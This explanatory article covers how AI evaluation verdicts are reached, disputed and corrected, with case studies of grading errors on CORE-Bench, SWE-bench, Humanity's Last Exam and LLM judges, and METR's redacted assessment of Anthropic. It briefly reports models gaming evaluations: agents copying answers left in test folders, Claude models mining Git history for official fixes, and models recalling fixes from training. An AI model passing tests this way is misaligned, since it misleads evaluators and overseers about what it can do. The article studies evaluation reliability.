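# Disputing and appealing AI evaluation results

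## What is an AI evaluation verdict, and what does it mean to contest one?

An AI evaluation tests an artificial intelligence system against some standard. The developer is the organisation that built the system, and the evaluator is whoever runs the test and issues the verdict. The verdict is the result that the evaluator publishes or that someone has to act on: a score, a grade, a pass or fail, or a finding that the system poses a certain risk. For many verdicts, software now grades the answers and no person decides each case. This makes testing cheap and fast, but one mistake in the grading software can make thousands of grades wrong before anyone notices.

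A developer that thinks a verdict is wrong can dispute it. A dispute is any formal objection, regardless of who decides it. A dispute is an appeal only if it is decided by someone who can change the verdict, so a rebuttal on the developer's own website is a dispute but not an appeal.

### How an evaluator reaches a verdict

An evaluator might want to know whether an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) can reproduce the numerical results of published research. It first chooses a standard, which defines exactly what it is measuring and what counts as success. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators, puts this step first because the purpose of a test shapes every later choice about tasks, scoring and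 reporting.

Then the evaluator writes tasks or borrows them from a public benchmark. In one task, the agent might get the code behind a paper and have to report what accuracy that code produces. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests checking that two experts, working separately, reach the same verdict on the same answer.

The evaluator runs the agent inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts and tools, enforces time limits and scores the output. Small choices about how to run the test can change the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* separates choices about set-up, such as the wording of the prompt, from choices about access, such as which company's servers run the model, and either can introduce bugs. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported from Epoch's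 work that one model's results on a set of hard science questions ranged from 74% to 80% depending on configuration.

A script, an LLM judge or a person then grades the agent's answer. A script can compare the agent's number with the expected one, and an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another system's output, can mark an essay against a written rubric. According to Anthropic, scripts are fast and reproducible but reject valid answers in forms nobody expected, while LLM judges can handle open-ended work but give varying grades and need checking against human ones. Human graders set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive.

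The evaluator then has to reduce many attempts to one number. If an agent succeeds at a task three times in four, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Both figures are valid summaries, the first for a tool where one good answer is enough and the second for a service that customers rely on every time. The number is also uncertain. On a test of 200 independent tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about five and a half points either way, so with a pass mark of 80%, chance would decide whether some systems pass. The US standards agency, NIST, published statistical methods for this problem in February 2026, using data from 22 models on three benchmarks.

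Someone still has to interpret the number. Developers do this with thresholds set in their safety frameworks. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes how developers must add safeguards and assess the remaining risk when a model crosses a capability threshold, for instance by substantially assisting weapons development. The last step is publication, where someone must also choose how much detail to give and which caveats to attach.

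### Who issues verdicts, and what depends on them

Benchmark groups such as ARC Prize publish scores on tests they designed. Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis rank models for buyers, and nonprofits such as METR focus on dangerous or highly autonomous behaviour. Governments evaluate models too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme in which NIST tests models on data their developers have not seen. Developers also grade their own systems and advertise the results.

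*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as checking developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. Some of this work has begun. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, on 16 November 2026. He argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research, another of the four, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessors should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

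The stakes of a verdict depend on who reads it. The audience for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from January 2026, includes procurement specialists, for whom a few points can decide a purchase. A finding about dangerous capability can delay a release. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, so legal duties may follow.

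### False fails and false passes

Suppose the agent reproducing a paper's results reports 96.12, and the right answer is 96.124991. If the task never asked for six decimal places but the script requires them, the agent gets no credit. This is a false fail, a verdict that marks down a system that meets the standard. Suppose a second agent cannot run the code, but finds a file of answers left in the test folder and copies the number. The script gives it full marks. This is a false pass, a verdict that clears a system that does not meet the standard.

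The rounding case is close to a real one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of this kind. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks asked for results nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95%, but Anthropic had also switched to a less restrictive harness, so the 53-point rise doesn't show how many of the original fails were false. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that as many as one benchmark in twenty is invalid.

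A high score on a test of dangerous capability counts against the system, so the same fault can produce opposite errors on different tests. If a hosting company serves a degraded copy of a model, or the model refuses some of the questions, its score drops. The lower score can cause a false fail on a mathematics test but a false pass on a test of whether the model can help build a weapon. The developer has no commercial reason to dispute the false pass.

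### Four grounds of dispute

The simplest objection is that the evaluator got the facts or the configuration wrong, for example by testing an old version or leaving a setting off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers a 2026 dispute of this kind. OpenAI argued that its model did better than ARC Prize's published score when the tester used a newer programming interface and two additional settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings open to every customer are acceptable, but a harness built for the benchmark is not. He added that using different settings for different developers creates a "potential parity issue".

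Configuration disputes are often about which product the number describes. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, and was then considering a return to 5.5% because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Both numbers may be accurate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a harder case, in which safeguards kept some test prompts from reaching Claude Fable 5. Evaluators who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal. They could either score it as a failure, which penalises the model for questions it never received, or let Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead, which credits Fable 5 with another model's work.

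A developer can also accept the configuration but object that the measurement was faulty. Anthropic recounts that METR found tasks in its own benchmark whose instructions were to reach a stated score, but whose grading code required the agent to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions were therefore graded lower than models that ignored them. To prove such a fault, a developer needs the record of the run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and of the LLM judge's grading, along with the model version and the exact code. A developer can also object, more subtly, that a test runs perfectly but measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of hacking competitions that may reward puzzle-solving instead of real offensive skill. Somebody has to examine the test's design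 to find that flaw, because running the test again would not expose it.

Sometimes a developer accepts a finding but objects to publishing it as written, for example because the report describes an unrepaired weakness or exposes trade secrets. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, call redaction a simple way to protect sensitive information, with good precedent. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a shortened version while boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full one. Developers could easily abuse this objection, because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing passage was sensitive or just embarrassing.

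The remaining objection is that the evaluator applied the wrong standard or drew the wrong conclusion from sound data. Anthropic mentions a simulated airline booking in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. The grader recorded a failure, which was correct under the rules as written. There may be no agreed rules for the gravest questions. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

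### The COMPAS dispute

A 2016 dispute over COMPAS shows that two parties can agree on the data and still reject each other's verdict. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica evaluated the tool and reached the verdict that it was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered with a 37-page critique. *Response to ProPublica*, a summary published under the company's later name, Equivant, objects that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the two groups' different rates of reoffending.

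ProPublica took the people who did not reoffend within two years and asked how often COMPAS had rated them above low risk. Northpointe took the people with higher ratings and asked how many went on to reoffend. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* yield both sets of figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk rating | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
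| Share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of people with a higher-risk rating who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first two rows support ProPublica, whose test statisticians call error rate balance. The last row supports Northpointe, whose test they call predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can satisfy both tests unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Write *p* for a group's reoffending rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR for the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The tool correctly flags a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the fraction who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false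 positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that in both groups 60% of flagged people reoffended and the tool missed 35% of reoffenders. The formula then gives false positive rates of 45% and 28%, a gap that comes entirely from the difference in *p*.

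*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right about what they had measured. Which measure should count is a separate question. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A source quoted in ProPublica's reply to the company said the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

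Northpointe also raised the other kinds of objection to ProPublica's analysis, which were easier to deal with. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the journalists admitted that 4 of 10,985 records in one analysis had overlapping time periods, but said that dropping them changed nothing. When Northpointe objected that they had grouped medium scores with high ones, they replied that counting only high scores widened the racial gap. They rejected the point about reoffending rates, citing a regression that adjusted for later reoffending, criminal history, age and gender and still found black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a larger error, putting the two-year reoffending rate at 36.2% rather than the 45.1% in ProPublica's data. Correcting it changed the kind of figure Northpointe relied on but barely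 changed ProPublica's error rates, so it could not settle which kind of figure should decide the question.

A defendant who contests his own COMPAS score is challenging a system's decision about him, whereas Northpointe challenged a judgment about its system. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people governed by AI systems need accessible ways to challenge them, impartial review and effective redress. These protections belong to the person affected, not to the developer.

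### When a dispute can come

A developer can first contest a verdict during pre-publication review, when the evaluator shows it a draft finding and hears its objections before anyone else sees the draft. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors at this point, without undue influence over the conclusions. A developer that objects to the form of publication has to do so at this stage, because the disclosure of confidential information can't be undone.

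After publication, a developer can ask for a correction, and Staufer and colleagues say an evaluation report should disclose how to request one. Readers also need to know when a score has changed, and why. After OpenAI's September revisions, Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested a norm that companies say what changed when they revise a published score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

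If the run itself was faulty, the remedy is a re-test. A re-test costs money, and because a model's outputs vary from run to run, the second score will differ somewhat even if nothing was wrong with the first. It can also be unfair to competitors. If an evaluator loosens its grading script for the developer that complained, it has to regrade everyone else's answers too, or the scores will no longer be comparable.

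An appeal to a separate body takes the decision away from the evaluator. This matters most when the objection is to the standard, because an evaluator that reruns its test under the same rules will usually get the same result. The separate body needs the power to change the verdict. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation, but an auditor could lose its accreditation while its earlier findings stood.

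Court is the last option. Judges can decide whether an evaluator broke a contract, defamed a developer or went beyond its legal authority, but they are less well placed to decide whether a result of 96.12 was close enough.

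## How often are automated verdicts wrong?

Published error rates for automated tests range from about 1% to more than 30%, partly because auditors count different things. Most count flawed tasks rather than wrong verdicts, but a flawed task can still produce the right verdict, because a model that has no idea how to solve the task fails with or without the flaw. The rates also depend on which answers the auditors rechecked. Auditors who recheck only failed answers can find false fails but not false passes.

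### Harness and grading on CORE-Bench

Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, raised its CORE-Bench score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading raised it to 95%, so grading faults account for about a third of the total rise. The maintainers regraded eight tasks by hand, all from fail to pass. They removed a ninth because its code needed a dataset from a web link that no longer works.

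Some of the false fails came from a tolerance rule that looks sensible. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should land. For *n* runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula is:

$$\bar{x} \pm t \cdot s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}$$

With three runs, *t* is 4.30, so the rule allows about five standard deviations either way. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, the standard deviation is zero, and so is the tolerance. In that case, an agent failed because its computer rounded the last digit differently. In other tasks, the agent failed despite using a correct method, because the maintainers had not foreseen it.

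Hardly any of these grading errors showed when the maintainers built the test, because the best agents then scored around 20%. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 have a grader that rejects correct answers. An agent that can solve 20 of the tasks loses about two points, and nearly all of its 82 failures are real. An agent that can solve 95 loses nine or ten points, and about two thirds of its failures are correct answers marked wrong. An error rate measured on weak models is therefore a poor guide to the rate for strong ones. Kapoor estimates that automated grading worked for roughly the first 80% of CORE-Bench and that the rest needed people.

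### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task gives the model a bug report from an open-source project and the code from before the repair. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that grade it. Those tests come from the human programmer's original repair, and the fix has to pass all of them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates the remaining error rate at 5–10%.

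That figure now looks too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't specify, and in 26 they checked for features it didn't include. The other seven had assorted problems.

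Nearly all of these faults produce false fails. The reviewers saw only tasks that a strong model struggled with, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody re-reviewed the other 362. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

### One disputed item, from bug report to correction

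One of the 82 is about pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that pyreverse ignored a declaration in their class, `a: str = None`, which marks a parameter as text. The user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

The bug can be fixed in several ways. Suppose a model writes the missing logic directly into the code that draws the diagram, and the diagram now comes out right. The grader's test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the human programmer happened to create while making the original repair. The bug report doesn't mention this function, and the model's code doesn't contain it. Python stops with the error "cannot import name 'get_annotation'" before running any of the tests, and the harness records a fail.

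To dispute this verdict, a developer needs the bug report, the test file and the error log. The log shows that the grader stopped at a missing name without checking a diagram. The bug report shows that the model could not have determined the name from the information it was given. An engineer can then settle the dispute by running the model's code on the user's example.

The evaluator could correct the item by adding the function's name to the task, which is quick but makes the task slightly easier. It could instead rewrite the test to inspect the diagram. This would accept any working fix, but it takes more effort and could also accept a bad one. OpenAI did neither because it had abandoned the whole benchmark.

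### SWE-Bench Pro has errors in both directions

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. This time, software screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34%.

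Most of the fault types again lead to false fails, but some tests were weak enough to pass an incomplete fix. The scores suggest that many passes on this benchmark mean little. Leading models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, at least 105 of those passes came on broken ones. A model might pass a broken task by guessing a hidden name, getting an incomplete fix past a weak test or remembering the published repair.

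*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The project's "is not one of" operator wrongly behaved like "is one of". The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so correct code returns true, but the test requires false, so a model passes only if it reproduces the bug. In another task, the original programmers had only adapted old tests to a new type of input, so no test checks the new feature.

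The company Datacurve tried to measure both kinds of error on a random sample. It drew 30 tasks and ran ten model configurations on each, three times over. An LLM judge then decided whether each attempt had really solved the problem. By that judge's count, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported, SWE-Bench Pro's tests failed 24% of correct solutions and passed 8.5% of incorrect ones. If a model truly solves a share *q* of the tasks, its expected score is then:

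$$0.76q + 0.085(1-q) = 0.085 + 0.675q$$

A model that solves 20% of tasks would score 22%, and one that solves 60% would score only 49%. The measured gap between any two models would be about a third smaller than the real gap.

These rates call for some caution. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, for which it reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. The sample had only 30 tasks, so a few bad ones can change the rates a lot. The formula also implies that a perfect model could score at most 76%, which leading models have already beaten, so the rates can't hold for every model. Still, this is one of the few audits designed to find false passes as well as false fails.

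### Wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

A question-and-answer test has no code to run, so its verdicts depend on the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions across the sciences and humanities. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong key easily meets that requirement. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that reviewers spent only minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. It also reported that FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, had found about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading.

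Phan and colleagues later did their own check of a health-focused set of questions and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. So part of the disagreement with FutureHouse was about how many experts must dissent before an answer is considered wrong.

The makers had also paid the public to find errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that they removed every error that participants correctly flagged, cut questions that a web search could easily answer, and finalized the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025. Participants had to report errors through a private form, and Scale AI disqualified anyone who posted one publicly. This kept the questions out of future training data, but also stopped outsiders from seeing which complaints the makers had rejected.

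Many errors remained after the search. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 HLE questions in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts reviewed each question, several strong models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. The team accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689.

Fewer than 73% of the answers were wrong, because many of the repaired questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which does not affect scores. Fixing faulty questions and answers raised models' accuracy by 30 to 40 points on the affected questions and by about 8 to 12 points overall. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on affected questions implies that roughly a quarter of the test's questions had a fault that could change a verdict.

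One such question was about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes each word, and a target model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models give the word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model is both draft and target. The two probabilities are then equal, so the target always accepts. The answer in the original key was "less than 1", because chips can round the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1. Under the old key, a model that correctly answered 1 got a false fail, and one that answered "less than 1" got a false pass.

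Across the whole test the corrections raised every model's score:

| Model | Score on original questions | Score after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

No model overtook another, so a buyer would have picked the same best model of the seven from either column. But with a pass mark of 40%, one model passes on the original questions and three pass on the corrected ones. These errors hurt developers most when a verdict depends on a fixed threshold.

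There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, although Qwen's gain was one of the smaller ones. They also used models to help find and repair faults, which could have biased some new answer keys towards the answers models tend to give, even though human experts made the final choice.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes HLE-Diamond in the current index and lists the original exam as legacy.

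Wrong keys seem to be much rarer on easier tests. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reported that the models' shared answer conflicted with the key on 69 questions, and that the key was wrong on 63 of them, or just over 1% of all the questions. This is again a minimum, since the method misses any wrong key that the models agree with. But evaluators can use it to find suspect questions easily, because the key is probably wrong when models from competing companies agree on a different answer.

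### How LLM judges err

An LLM judge can grade the same answer differently the second time, whereas a wrong answer key or a bad test produces the same error every time. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how often LLM judgments vary in this way, using a wargame-style exercise. Scripted players propose actions and state their chances of success. A judge sets a difficulty for each action, which succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus a modifier reaches that difficulty. Epstein kept 378 actions and their die rolls fixed and changed only the judging.

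In one example, a player claims a 60% chance of success and rolls a 10. Under the exercise's rulebook, a 60% chance means a difficulty of 9, and the player's arguments add 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the difficulty and bonus itself, it set a difficulty of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

Judges were much less consistent when they had more freedom. When they started from the rulebook's difficulty number and could adjust it, Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9% of outcomes on a second run and Gemini changed 6.1%. When they set the difficulty themselves, Claude changed 15.9% and Gemini 13.5%. Replacing one judge with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than running the same judge again, and nine games were too few to confirm that difference. Epstein thinks the common set-up in AI evaluation,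 where the prompt contains a rubric and the judge chooses the score, is closest to letting judges set the difficulty themselves.

He also broke down the variance in the success probabilities that the rulings implied. The actions themselves explained 34.0%, the choice of judge 1.0%, the method 0.2%, and particular combinations of judge and method 5.6%. The design did not explain the remaining 59.2%. So neither judge was much harsher than the other on average, but they disagreed about which actions should succeed.

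An overall pass rate hides this kind of disagreement. The rulebook passed 271 of the 378 actions and a panel of four LLM judges passed 279, but the panel changed 40 outcomes, 24 from fail to pass and 16 from pass to fail. These changes matter more to a developer facing a single serious finding than to one worried about its total score, because a free judge asked again has a real chance of ruling the other way.

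Epstein measured inconsistency rather than error, because nobody knows the right ruling in a wargame. He had not yet repeated the experiment on ordinary rubric grading. If rubric grading behaves the same way, though, the results imply a minimum error rate. When two runs disagree about whether an answer meets a standard, one of them must be wrong. A judge that changes 16% of its verdicts between runs is therefore wrong at least 8% of the time on average, even if it is right whenever the runs agree.

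Repeated runs do not expose a judge's consistent biases. According to Epstein's review of earlier research, Zheng and colleagues (2023) named three: favouring an answer because of its position, favouring longer answers, and favouring the judge's own writing. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models that are better at recognising their own text favour it more strongly. Evaluators can detect position bias by showing the judge two answers in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes. Length bias is harder to test for, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

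The usual evidence that an AI judge is sound is its agreement with human graders. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. But Thakur and colleagues (2025) showed that high agreement can hide large differences in scores. Suppose 50 of 100 answers deserve to pass. A judge that wrongly passes 20 bad answers gives a pass rate of 70%, while one that wrongly fails 20 good answers gives a pass rate of 30%. Both agree with the human graders on 80 of the 100 answers.

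A strict rubric makes a judge more consistent, but the rubric itself can still be wrong. Even a perfectly consistent grader would have failed Opus 4.5 for the loophole it used in the simulated airline booking.

### Why false passes go unreported

A developer has a reason to read the transcript when its model fails a task, and often has the evidence to complain, but has little reason to look when the model passes. A competitor that suspects a mistake usually can't see the run. Audits also tend to focus on failures. OpenAI's second review of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that o3 had trouble solving, and CORE-Bench's maintainers mostly hand-checked the tasks that Opus 4.5 had not solved. If the grader had also passed some wrong answers, the 95% score is too high, and rechecking the failures could not have revealed it.

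People who look for false passes find plenty of them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that several tests for AI agents inflated scores. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes on tasks where the agent was supposed to leave the customer database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues calculated that this kind of fault overstated performance by 38%. SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, did not fully block agents' access to the answers, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, used an LLM judge that nobody had checked, and it inflated scores by 1.4–5.2%. By contrast, OSWorld, a test of computer use, understated performance on one group of tasks by 28% because websites it used had changed since its designers wrote the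 grading code.

Automated auditors may be worse than people at finding weak tests. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the reviewers working with AI agents did so in 4.1%. An evaluator that relies on AI to clean up its tests could therefore remove most false fails but leave many false passes.

Running tests also doesn't show whether a model worked out a repair or copied it. Some coding tasks come with the project's Git history, a record of changes that may include the official fix. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Shi reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from this history in 25% of the runs examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%. Gemini models did so in about 1%, and Shi saw no cases among GPT models. These figures count attempts to recover a fix, whether or not they succeeded,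 and the summary does not give the number of runs examined.

A model can also pass a task by recalling the fix from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each, and each of the three reproduced the official fix or exact task details for some tasks. Recalled code may work, but the passing verdict is still false if the standard is the ability to repair unfamiliar software.

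Someone other than the developer has to look for passes like that. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes an audit trail for every leaderboard. It would include audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is useful only if auditors choose the subset without regard to which tasks the models failed. A model that passes 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%. If auditors examine only its failures and throw out 82 of them, its score rises to 96%, and any false passes among the 400 still count.

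## How can a developer dispute an AI evaluation today?

A developer's options for disputing an AI evaluation depend on who issued the result, because most evaluations are still done under voluntary agreements. New audit laws may give some developers a formal right of appeal. If the evaluator used confidential information, the two sides will usually have agreed in advance what the developer can see and remove before publication. A public leaderboard may have a written procedure for objections, but otherwise the developer may have to dispute its score publicly.

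### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable without publishing everything. Some of the company's safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators see it privately and then share evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted, but a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026) said that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

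Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and shows what such terms mean in practice. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with researchers, but could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

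Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not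 discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information.

The published evidence supports a much vaguer conclusion than the one METR reached. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis found the score rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. Progress that took a year at the old rate would take about eleven months at 1.1 times that rate and about four months at 2.9 times.

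METR got from that range to "about twice" partly by using evidence that readers can't see. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration can continue. He reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. A sceptic could just as reasonably disregard evidence that nobody can check. Redactions can therefore make readers trust a verdict less, even if nobody disputes the verdict.

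### Power over the evidence, and no dispute over the finding

Anthropic did not contest METR's conclusions. AP (2026) reported the main result the day METR published it. Brinsa quotes a social media response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

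In the November assessment, Anthropic accepted METR's conclusion but had control over the evidence. To dispute a finding, a developer has to say what is wrong with it, and the evaluator can then reply. To redact a passage under these terms, the developer only needs the information to be non-public, so it can use redaction against a correct finding as easily as against a wrong one. It can't use redaction to replace the evaluator's conclusion with its own. Anthropic could also limit the evidence at an earlier stage by turning down METR's requests for data.

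METR and Anthropic did disagree about one judgment Anthropic had made of its own models. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR reviews parts of them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on the same day as the assessment and under the same redaction terms. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in Anthropic's August report was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as going further and saying that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked already crossed to her.

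Brinsa writes that Anthropic's own figures for how much AI was accelerating research were close to two. The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

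The private report's wording was not public, so Anthropic could presumably have redacted it. Instead, Anthropic seems to have let METR publish a comparison that made its own report look overconfident. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not redact simply to avoid embarrassment, although it doesn't show that every redaction was necessary.

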